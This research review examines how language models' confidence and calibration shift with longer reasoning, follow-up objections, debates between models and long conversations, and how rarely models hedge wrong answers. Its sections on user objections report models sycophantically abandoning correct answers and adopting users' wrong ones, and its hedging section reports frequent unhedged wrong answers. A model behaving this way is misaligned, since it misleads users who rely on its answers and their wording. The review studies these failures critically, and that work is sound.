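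The same change would probably be harmful on harder problems. Irrelevant text lowered all five models' accuracy on the olympiad problems, so the models would become more overconfident even if their confidence stayed the same. Measuring their confidence on those problems, with the reasoning held fixed, would settle whether the change is harmful.

### When longer reasoning seems to hurt calibration

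Unlike Shakespeare, a model's own reasoning can contain new steps that bear on the answer, so higher confidence after reasoning may be justified.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that too much reasoning makes models overconfident. In their explanation, the first few steps commit the model to a hypothesis. Each later step builds on the earlier ones, so the reasoning becomes more consistent and the model more confident, whether or not the hypothesis is right.

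They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, using four instructions that asked for progressively more reasoning. Mean confidence in the table is their reported accuracy plus their reported overconfidence gap.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | +49.3 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | +24.9 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | +33.6 | 0.050 |
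| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | +24.5 | 0.015 |

The four ECE values can't be right, since each is smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. That gap also contradicts the paper's main claim, because it halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning. Confidence rose by 3 points and accuracy by 28, so the model must often have corrected answers it got wrong without reasoning. Only the step from light to medium reasoning fits the theory, and the sample is too small to rely on. Across the whole study, only 42% of replies contained a usable answer and confidence value.

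Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to guess how confident scientists were in statements from reports by the UN's climate panel. The scientists had labelled their confidence as low, medium, high or very high, but the models couldn't see the labels. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget grew, it increasingly overstated the scientists' confidence, and beyond modest budgets its accuracy stopped improving or fell.

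Most calibration studies measure a different kind of overconfidence. A model that guesses "very high" when the scientists wrote "medium" has overstated the strength of a scientific finding, but it may have little confidence in its own guess. So the result doesn't show that more reasoning makes models too sure of their answers.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models from early 2025, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on questions with known answers. With more reasoning effort, the models became more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong.

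Confidence on wrong answers is hard to compare across effort levels because the set of wrong answers changes. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong at low effort, and more reasoning corrects the 20 it was least sure of and leaves the other 20 unchanged. Average confidence on the wrong answers then rises, although the model's confidence in those 20 hasn't changed. Comparing only the questions that the model got wrong at every effort level would avoid this problem.

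Mei and colleagues also had a model read its completed reasoning and rate its confidence in the original answer again, leaving both the reasoning and the answer unchanged. Some prompts explicitly asked it to look for flaws. Rating again improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### When reasoning helps

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models, built on four models of about 32 billion parameters, with versions that don't reason at length. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination they used.

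Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time, compared with 64% for its non-reasoning counterpart, but its ECE was lower (0.209 compared with 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 compared with 0.643).

Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in the text they write before answering. Qwen3-32B is the exception, because the same weights can run with thinking on or off. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.207 without thinking and 0.063 with it. But its published results with thinking on are identical to those of QwQ, a separately trained model, on all six sets of questions. One set of figures is probably a copying error, so the comparison is unreliable.

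The better evidence comes from tracking a model's confidence as it reasons. Yoon and colleagues interrupted models at different points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence rating. The reasoning models' calibration steadily improved as they reasoned further. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and some got worse. In one example, the model answered "Cleisthenes" throughout, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

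Calibration got worse when the researchers removed the parts of the reasoning where a model explored alternatives or went back on an earlier step. Asking the model to reason about its confidence helped only a little. Models without special training also improved when examples in the prompt led them to explore alternatives, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on that training.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found a similar benefit from long reasoning on problems with many correct answers, such as listing every valid course timetable. A model is overconfident on these problems if it assigns high confidence to its list being complete when many solutions are missing. On the timetabling task, the calibration error with short reasoning was above 78 points for all three model families. Long reasoning reduced it by at least 18 points.

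When Guan and colleagues stopped the long reasoning at successive points, later stops gave more complete lists and lower confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath's theory predicts the opposite. On these tasks, further reasoning often finds solutions that the model had missed, which is a good reason to doubt that the list is complete.

Yoon et al. and Guan et al. mainly compared long reasoning with short or ordinary reasoning, while Mei et al. increased the effort of models that already reasoned at length. Reasoning can therefore improve calibration at first, while extra effort later adds more confidence than accuracy. Consistent with this, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more often at high effort than at medium effort when it didn't know the answer.

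Correlations with length can't settle the question, because models usually write more about problems that are difficult for them. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that discards reasoning with low token probabilities. On the reasoning it studied, much of what the method detected was length, and shorter reasoning is more often correct. Researchers therefore need to vary the amount of reasoning on the same problem.

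### Suppressing and injecting phrases

In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used 21,500 multiple-choice questions to test whether changing a few phrases in a model's reasoning could shift its confidence. After a model had reasoned, they added "So, the answer is" and recorded its probability for each option. They then used a regression to identify phrases of one to five words associated with higher or lower confidence.

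The results don't always match what a human reader would expect. In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, "options hmm" and "answer wait let" were associated with higher confidence, while "perhaps", "consider" and "really stuck" were associated with lower confidence. (The phrases look odd because the analysis left out some common words.) This correlation doesn't show that the phrases cause the change in confidence. A model may write "really stuck" because the problem is hard, and the difficulty itself may lower its confidence.

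Ozaki and colleagues therefore told the models either to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to higher confidence (suppression) or to use them (injection). The suppression prompt also included a warning that such phrases lead to overconfidence, so the researchers tested a version without the warning. The table gives ECE.

| Model | No change | Suppression | Suppression, no warning | Injection |
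|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.323 | 0.312 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.404 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.209 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.287 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.196 | 0.132 |

Suppressing the phrases lowered ECE in six of the seven models, which the paper presents as evidence that the phrases affect confidence. But injecting them also lowered ECE in five, when it should have made calibration worse if the phrases caused overconfidence. For Nemotron, most of the benefit of suppression disappeared without the warning about overconfidence, so the model was probably responding mainly to that warning.

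Changes in accuracy also make the results harder to interpret. For the Qwen3-based DeepSeek model, suppression raised accuracy by 6.7 points and lowered ECE by 3.2, so its calibration could have improved without any drop in confidence. With injection, Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 24.5%, about the level of random guessing. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE, so the model's mean confidence after injection was at most 38%. It had been above 66.0% before, because the model was overconfident, so phrases meant to raise confidence came with a very large drop in confidence.

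The control experiment isn't convincing either as evidence that the choice of phrases matters. Suppressing randomly chosen phrases worsened ECE in all seven models, but it also lowered accuracy by more than 10 points in six of them, and by 47 points in Phi-4-reasoning. Avoiding a few arbitrary phrases shouldn't make a model so much worse at answering questions, so the instruction probably disrupted its reasoning in some other way.

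The method also failed on two Llama models. Suppression raised Llama 3.3 70B's ECE from 0.121 to 0.146 and lowered its accuracy by 10 points. In a Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1, ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy dropped from 62.0% to 25.1%.

Ozaki and colleagues found no consistent link between the length of the reasoning and confidence. At any given length, average confidence was almost the same whether the phrases were suppressed, injected or left alone. This counts against length as the explanation, but also against the phrases, since changing them should have changed confidence. Answer probabilities may have too little room to change, since they are usually close to 100% after written reasoning.

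A better intervention avoided the effect of the warning by lowering the probability of the phrases as the model wrote, without mentioning them in the prompt. A mild penalty reduced ECE in several models and mostly preserved accuracy, while a complete ban often didn't help. However, the intervention still changes the model's reasoning and may change its answer. To isolate the phrases' effect, researchers could insert or delete one phrase in finished reasoning and measure the model's confidence in the same answer again.

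## Studies of drift over several turns

In a conversation, a model's confidence can shift because of its own earlier answers, pressure from a user, or debate with another model. Its earlier answers have had no consistent effect on its stated confidence. User pressure often makes a model abandon correct answers, while the probability it gives to its answers stays high. Debate raises stated confidence, and accuracy can rise too.

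### The model's own earlier answers

Harshavardhan preregistered the prediction that models would become more confident as they elaborated on their own answers. Each model answered a question, then four neutral follow-ups such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" The table shows the average change in stated confidence from the first turn to the fifth, in percentage points.

| Model | Factual | Technical | Open-ended | All questions |
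|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9.4 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +0.7 |

The predicted rise didn't appear. Claude's confidence fell significantly (p = 0.029), and the other two models' barely moved.

Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model in these conversations, five of each type, so almost all of Claude's drop comes from five open-ended questions. The zeros for factual questions are also weak evidence against a rise. All three models started at about 98% to 100% on factual and technical questions, so they had little room to rise.

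It's also unclear where the confidence values came from. According to the paper, they came from the follow-up "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?", but this appeared only once per question, and measuring a change between two turns takes two values. The follow-up also doesn't call for a number. Being prompted to name weak points could itself have lowered Claude's confidence, and the control, a set of fresh runs, had no such follow-up.

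The expected calibration error (ECE) is even harder to interpret because it requires marking every answer right or wrong, and a third of the questions had no single correct answer.

| ECE | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, turns of a conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, turns of a conversation | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, fresh runs | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

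If a model is fully confident on 15 questions, its ECE is 0.333 when the scorer marks five answers wrong and zero when it marks them all right. The scorer could have produced Gemini's drop in the fresh runs, which share no memory, by rejecting the five open-ended answers once and accepting them afterwards. Harshavardhan notes that the swings occur mainly on the open-ended questions and that their scoring may be noisy. GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.629 is too high for five wrong answers to explain. Perhaps the scorer marked some replies to "Is there anything important you would add to your previous response?" wrong because they didn't repeat the answer.

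The remaining evidence shows only that, on five open-ended questions, Claude became less confident as it elaborated, and that its confidence fell more than in fresh runs. A better test would use hard questions with known answers and ask for a numerical confidence estimate at every turn.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used a larger sample and more than one measure. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and was then asked to answer again, changing its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Accuracy fell slightly, from 59.5% to 57.0%. Stated confidence fell by 10 points, but the likelihood of the answer (the geometric mean of its token probabilities) rose by 14. Text that already appears in the context is easier to predict, so the higher likelihood may show only that the model was repeating itself.

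The drop in stated confidence also depended on the model, since Phi-4's stated confidence rose after the same request. Models are more confident in an answer placed in their own turn, but that doesn't mean their confidence keeps growing as the conversation continues.

### Longer conversations with and without new information

Confidence could also rise just because a conversation gets longer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this with games where a model gets clues about a hidden object or city and guesses after each one. They added either a real clue or an exchange that gave no new information ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes.").

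The table shows average confidence in the city game on three measures: stated confidence, the probability of "True" as a verdict on the model's guess, and P(Sufficient). P(Sufficient) is the probability the model gives to the claim that the clues so far leave only one possible answer.

| Model | Measure | Before | After an empty exchange | After a real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Stated confidence | 71.3 | 73.7 | 83.8 |
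| Llama 3.1 8B | Probability of "True" | 73.6 | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Probability of "True" | 52.0 | 66.6 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | P(Sufficient) | 14.3 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | P(Sufficient) | 65.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the empty exchange raised the probability of "True" slightly more than a real clue did. But empty exchanges did not generally raise this probability, and in the object game they lowered it by 3.9 points on average. Across 40 combinations of model, measure and game, real clues changed confidence significantly in 27 and empty exchanges did so in 18.

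Zhang and colleagues recommend P(Sufficient) because it often falls after an empty exchange and rises after a real clue. In the last row, however, Qwen2.5 72B's value fell about as much after a real clue as after an empty exchange. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B's average calibration error was 5.3 points with P(Sufficient), compared with 65.5 with stated confidence. But accuracy was only 18.6%, so any measure with low values would have done well.

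The researchers also put all the clues into a single message. Accuracy stayed about the same, but Llama 3.1 8B's probability of "True" in the city game fell from 80.7% to 51.6%. The larger Llama model's stated confidence rose from 80.6% to 87.7%. Dividing the same information into turns can therefore shift confidence in either direction.

### Calibration after a user objects

A different team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, defined a version of ECE for a given turn T:

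ECE@T = sum over bins k of (n_Tk / n_T) × |accuracy_Tk − confidence_Tk|

Here n_T is the number of answers at turn T, and n_Tk is the number of those in bin k. The metric is ordinary ECE computed on the answers from one turn, so good calibration at the first turn can't offset poor calibration at the second.

The researchers asked a model a question, then replied to its answer with one of eight short messages, such as "Are you certain about that?" or "I would say the answer should be A. How about you?" They call this persuasion, although the messages contain no arguments. When they measured confidence by the likelihood of the answer, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA rose from 6.43% at the first turn to 26.41% at the second.

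Accuracy fell because far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The team also calculated the likelihood of the same second-turn answers from the question alone, without the rest of the conversation, which helps us find out whether confidence contributed too. Since the answers are identical, lost accuracy can't explain the difference between the last two columns.

| Model | First answer | Second answer, full conversation | Second answer, question only |
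|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 26.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2% | 15.5% | 10.3% |

When the models' answers are scored given only the question, without the conversation, expected calibration error (ECE) returns almost to its first-turn level in all three models. The answers had become less accurate, but they were also less likely given the question alone. Including the conversation raised their likelihood without improving accuracy.

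Tran's experiment fits this explanation. After the user objected and named a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 15 points and the average likelihood of its answers rose by 2. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 17 points, mostly because accuracy fell without the drop in confidence that should have accompanied it.

### Measures that disagree about one conversation

Tran measured several kinds of confidence in the same conversations. The table shows average changes for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points.

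| User's second message | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks it to answer again | −2.5 | −10 | +14 | +1 |
| Says the answer is correct | −3 | −10 | +14 | 0 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | −15 | −17 | +2 | −26 |
| Objects and names the right answer | +25 | −15 | +9 | 0 |

All four messages would appear to lower confidence if a study measured only stated confidence, and to raise it if the study measured only likelihood.

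The measures also differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones after the user names a wrong answer. The AUROC of likelihood fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while the AUROC of the probability of "True" stayed at about 0.86. When the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, its probability of "True" dropped by 85 points on average. For this model, asking whether the new answer is true would therefore reveal many changes from right to wrong that likelihood misses.

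The two studies appear to contradict each other on stated confidence. Both tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, but after an objection, ECE rose from 43.6% to 58.2% in Zhang and colleagues' test and fell from 49.7% to 37.5% in Tran's. The studies differed in how they asked for confidence and how they challenged the model.

Tran's model was also very underconfident both before and after the objection. Its average stated confidence was 28% before, when it was 59% accurate, and 10% after, when it was 44% accurate. Using these averages, we can split each ECE into an overconfident part, which fell from about 0.09 to 0.02, and an underconfident part, which fell from about 0.40 to 0.36. ECE therefore fell mainly because the model was less often overconfident.

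### A probe trained for each turn

Zhang and colleagues reduced the calibration error with a probe called MTCal, a small network that estimates confidence from the language model's internal activity. They trained it in three steps:

1. They had the language model answer questions, objected to its answers, and used another model to judge each reply.
2. For each turn, they sorted the answers into bins by likelihood and calculated the accuracy of each bin.
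3. They trained the probe to predict that accuracy from the activity in the language model's last layer, leaving the language model itself unchanged.

For example, if second-turn answers with a likelihood between 0.9 and 1.0 are right 60% of the time, the target is 60% for every answer in that bin. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the probe reduced second-turn ECE from 26.41% to 2.31%. A version trained without separating the turns reduced it only to 21.29%, so most of the benefit came from training on each turn separately.

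In one conversation, the model named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster and kept that answer through two objections. The probe's confidence score rose from 0.65 to 0.75. The score fell to 0.44 when the model then switched to a wrong answer, Henry of Grosmont.

The probe needs access to the model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial systems. It also needs answers from several turns that have been judged. The researchers used 800 questions for training and 200 for validation. A probe trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on two other question sets, but the objections came from the same list of eight.

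The probe may also learn little about individual answers. Its targets depend only on the turn and the likelihood bin, so a table of bin accuracies for each turn might do as well. The paper doesn't make that comparison or report AUROC. Averaged over all turns, the Brier score improved only from 0.222 to 0.200.

### When an objection improves accuracy

The system prompt in Zhang and colleagues' experiment restricted replies to one brief phrase, usually one to four words, which may have caused much of the damage. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave models a multiple-choice question, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and allowed them either 96 or 1,024 tokens before the final answer. The table shows results on MMLU.

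| Model | Token limit | Change in accuracy | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | −1.3 points | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | +5.7 points | 13.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | −2.6 points | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | +3.8 points | 12.6% | 43.1% |

With more room to reason, the models corrected many more wrong answers, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. If a is accuracy before the objection, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, accuracy changes by

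(1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B with the longer limit, the change in accuracy is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057. An objection raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), so the same model can gain accuracy on a hard test and lose it on an easy one. OLMo-2 7B gained 2.2 points on MMLU, where it started at 59.0%, but lost 1.2 points on a science test, where it started at 76.6%. Neither change was statistically significant.

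The models' initial confidence partly predicted which right answers they would abandon. For Qwen3-4B, the probability of the chosen letter predicted this with an AUROC of 0.75 under the shorter limit and 0.80 under the longer one. Even under the longer limit, the model abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. Lee didn't measure calibration after the objection, so we don't know whether longer replies also prevent the rise in ECE.

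The content of the user's message matters too. Sycophancy benchmarks measure how readily models defer to users, but *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that they hold constant details such as whether the user names an answer. Tran varied this detail on the same 200 questions, of which Qwen2.5-7B had initially answered 119 correctly.

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
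|---|---|---|
| Says the answer is wrong, names no other | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| Names a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |

In Tran's study, models rarely corrected a wrong answer unless the user supplied the right one. But they abandoned almost as many right answers when the user objected without naming another answer as when the user suggested a wrong one. Tran's conclusion that the user's suggested answer matters rather than the objection therefore holds for corrections but not for abandoned right answers.

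Accepting a user's suggestion can be reasonable, because users sometimes know the answer. *BASIL* (2025) therefore treats the user's belief as evidence and compares how far the model shifts when the same belief is attributed to the user and to a third party. Any extra shift when the belief is the user's is a better sign of sycophancy than the total shift. Tran's figures suggest that Qwen2.5-7B hardly distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. It corrected 70% of its wrong answers when the user named the right answer, and abandoned 65% of its right answers when the user named a wrong one.

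Newer models can also adopt users' wrong answers under pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested this with image questions that the models had answered correctly without pressure. The user asserted a wrong answer either in the same message as the question or after the model had answered. The table shows how often the model's final answer matched the user's wrong one, averaged over five kinds of pressure.

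| Model | Pressure with the question | Pressure after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

If models anchored strongly on their own answers, the second column would be consistently lower, but it was clearly lower only for Grok. When the pressure came with the question, models adopted the wrong answer 58% of the time on average if the user simply asserted it and 24% if the user expressed strong conviction, so a confident tone didn't make the wrong answer more persuasive. Islam and colleagues scored answers and reasoning, so their results don't show whether the models were confident in the answers they adopted.

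### Debates between models

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran three-round policy debates among ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model privately stated its chance of winning after each of its speeches.

| Opponent | After the opening speech | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
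| An identical copy, with a stated 50% chance of winning | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Only one side of a debate can win, so calibrated confidence must average 50% across the two sides. After debates between different models, average confidence was 33 points too high. When a model debates an identical copy of itself, a difference in skill can't justify either side's confidence.

Each model rated its chances before it saw the opponent's speech for that round. It had therefore seen one of its own speeches and none of the opponent's when it gave its opening rating, and three of its own and two of the opponent's when it gave its last. As the evidence became more balanced, its confidence should have moved towards 50%. However, these debates had no correct answer, and each model had to defend an assigned side. They test how well a model judges its own performance, which may differ from its confidence in a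 fact.

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that have correct answers. One model answered, and the other criticised the answer. If they disagreed, the exchange continued for up to four rounds, and either model could change its position.

Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Confidence also rose. A model that accepted its opponent's answer often became more confident in that answer than it had been in its own, and a model that defended its answer didn't become less confident. The second speaker was also very confident whenever it agreed immediately, even if the first speaker had been unsure.

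Some extra confidence after agreement is justified. If two models are right 84% and 78% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right with probability

(0.84 × 0.78) / (0.84 × 0.78 + 0.16 × 0.22) = 0.95

The second model had the first one's answer in its context, and this version of DeepSeek-R1 is built on an earlier Qwen model, so the two models' errors are probably related. The justified rise in confidence is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent.

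Vamosi and Forkert don't report whether average confidence rose more than accuracy, so the debates may have improved or worsened calibration. The prompt told the first speaker to be confident, and stated confidence never fell below 60%. Models were more likely to give way to a more confident opponent, but it's unclear whether they responded to the stated number or whether confident opponents had better arguments. In 577 cases, debate corrected a wrong answer the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

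### Beliefs, tasks and personas over long contexts

Other studies of long contexts follow opinions, task performance or personality. These can change without any change in a model's confidence in its answers.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral, safety and political questions, gave them a task that filled the context, and asked again. They measured how often a model switched sides, how far its agreement with a statement moved on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often its choice of action implied a different view. GPT-5 switched sides on 54.7% of the moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate. It switched sides on 13.5% of the political questions after reading long texts and on 1.7% after doing its own research. Grok 4 switched sides on 27.2% of the political questions after reading.

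The agreement scale measures agreement rather than confidence, so a rating of 70 for a policy doesn't mean the model sees a 70% chance that it is right. Most of these questions have no correct answer to check. The scoring also counts movement away from the model's original side as positive. A rating of 95 can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95, so random variation alone would produce some apparent drift. Interpreting small shifts therefore requires a comparison with repeated questions in fresh contexts.

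In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared giving models complete instructions in one message with revealing the same instructions over several turns. Task performance was 39% lower on average with several turns, across six kinds of task. They divided the loss into aptitude (how well a model does at its best) and reliability (how consistent it is across repeated attempts). Most of the loss was in reliability, and a model that made a mistake usually didn't recover from it.

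The guessing games, by contrast, showed almost no loss of accuracy when clues came over several turns. This may be because the researchers had fixed those conversations in advance, so the context contained clues but none of the model's own guesses. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, a premature answer could stay in the context and mislead the model later. Irrelevant earlier turns can also shorten a model's reasoning, which might add to the loss of accuracy in those conversations.

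Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do worse over several turns because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lose the ability to do the task. Training results from Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, support the view that the ability remains. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, trained to reproduce their own single-turn behaviour in conversations, reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Neither explanation predicts whether confidence falls along with performance, and if it doesn't, the models become more overconfident.

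Instructions can also lose their effect as a conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had pairs of chatbots with different system prompts talk to each other and measured how well they kept following those prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly within eight rounds. The researchers attribute part of this drift to attention decay, in which the system prompt has less influence on each new token as the conversation gets longer.

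Studies measure persona drift in different ways. *SPASM* (2026) asks a simulated person fixed questions about their concerns, emotions and motives at set turns. It converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measures the distance from the original answer. That distance would also grow if the model expressed the same view in different words. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model's internal activity moves from the pattern associated with its usual assistant role. Models drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in those about coding. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models and found that larger ones drifted more and that assigning a persona didn't reliably reduce drift.

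None of these measures captures confidence in an answer, but such drift could still affect hedging. Suppose a model's system prompt includes an instruction to flag doubtful claims, and the model has stopped following it by the eighth round. Its replies would then sound more certain even if its answer probabilities hadn't changed. To test this, researchers could ask factual questions at set points in a long conversation and record the model's wording, stated confidence, answer probabilities and accuracy each time.

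## Observation of the hedging that models produce unasked

Most chatbot users never ask for a percentage. They decide from the wording whether an answer needs checking, so the hedges that models produce unasked are closer to what users see than stated confidence is. In a recent test of five open-weight models, only about a quarter of wrong answers contained a hedge. Hedging also varies with the style and emotional content of the surrounding text, and answers that use the same phrase can differ widely in accuracy from one task to another.

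### Few hedges, and readers who trust plain answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. With a plain prompt, 5% of answers contained a hedge or booster according to the paper's text, but 0% according to its table. When the prompt asked for expressions of certainty, about 65% of answers contained one, and six of the nine models used boosters more often than hedges. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy but was unreliable.

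The team also tested how people react to such wording. Twenty-five participants saw hard trivia questions about capital cities with only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on both answers with boosters and plain statements almost 90% of the time, and on hedged answers about 10% of the time. Leaving out a hedge therefore had about the same effect as adding "I'm certain".

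In a second experiment, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen correctly. When boosters always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, participants chose correctly 97% of the time. When five of the first 20 rounds instead had a wrong answer with a booster, participants chose correctly only 86% of the time in the rounds where the wording was reliable. When those five rounds had a right answer with a hedge, participants recovered to 98%. In these small groups, wrong answers with boosters had a more lasting effect on participants' accuracy than right answers with hedges.

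### Wrong answers from newer models

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured unrequested hedging in five newer open-weight models. They asked 142 factual questions in two versions, a full one and a reduced one that lacks the referent, the person or thing that the question is about. For example, they reduced a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of to "Of which tribe was this chief?" In the system prompt, they told the models to give accurate and concise answers but didn't mention confidence.

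Two of the researchers scored the replies by hand. They marked each one as right, wrong or an abstention, and counted requests for the missing information as abstentions. They also classified the wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or, if it was neither, in the middle.

| Model | Abstained, reduced question | Errors, full question | Errors, reduced question | Wrong answers without a hedge |
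|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
| All five | 33.7% | 39.1% | 52.0% | 75.3% |

The error rates exclude abstentions. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, although the figure was about 20 points lower for Gemma 4 than for Gemma 3.

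The models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a difference too small to be of much use. If a hedge is counted as either present or absent, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, or 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 using all three categories. A user who checked only the hedged answers would have looked up about 200 of 1,169 answers and caught about 128 of the 518 errors.

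### When the question lacks its referent

Without the referent, the models abstained on about a third of the questions, and the error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Because of the abstentions, the two rates cover different sets of questions, but errors also rose in the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question. In those cases, removing the referent turned 97 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones.

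A model that answers such a question has to guess which chief or team the user means, so a hedge would be appropriate. The table shows how often the models hedged. The last column is calculated from the study's other figures.

| Question | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | All answers hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8.2% | 22.3% | 14% |
| Reduced | 16.4% | 27.3% | 22% |

The rise in hedging on wrong answers, from 22.3% to 27.3%, could easily be chance (p = 0.27). With about 250 wrong answers per version, a simple calculation puts the change roughly between −2 and +12 points, so a modest increase remains possible. Sadi and colleagues therefore go too far when they summarise the result as no change in verbal uncertainty. Hedging across all answers rose by about 8 points, but much of that rise came from correct answers, so hedges became no better as a sign of error.

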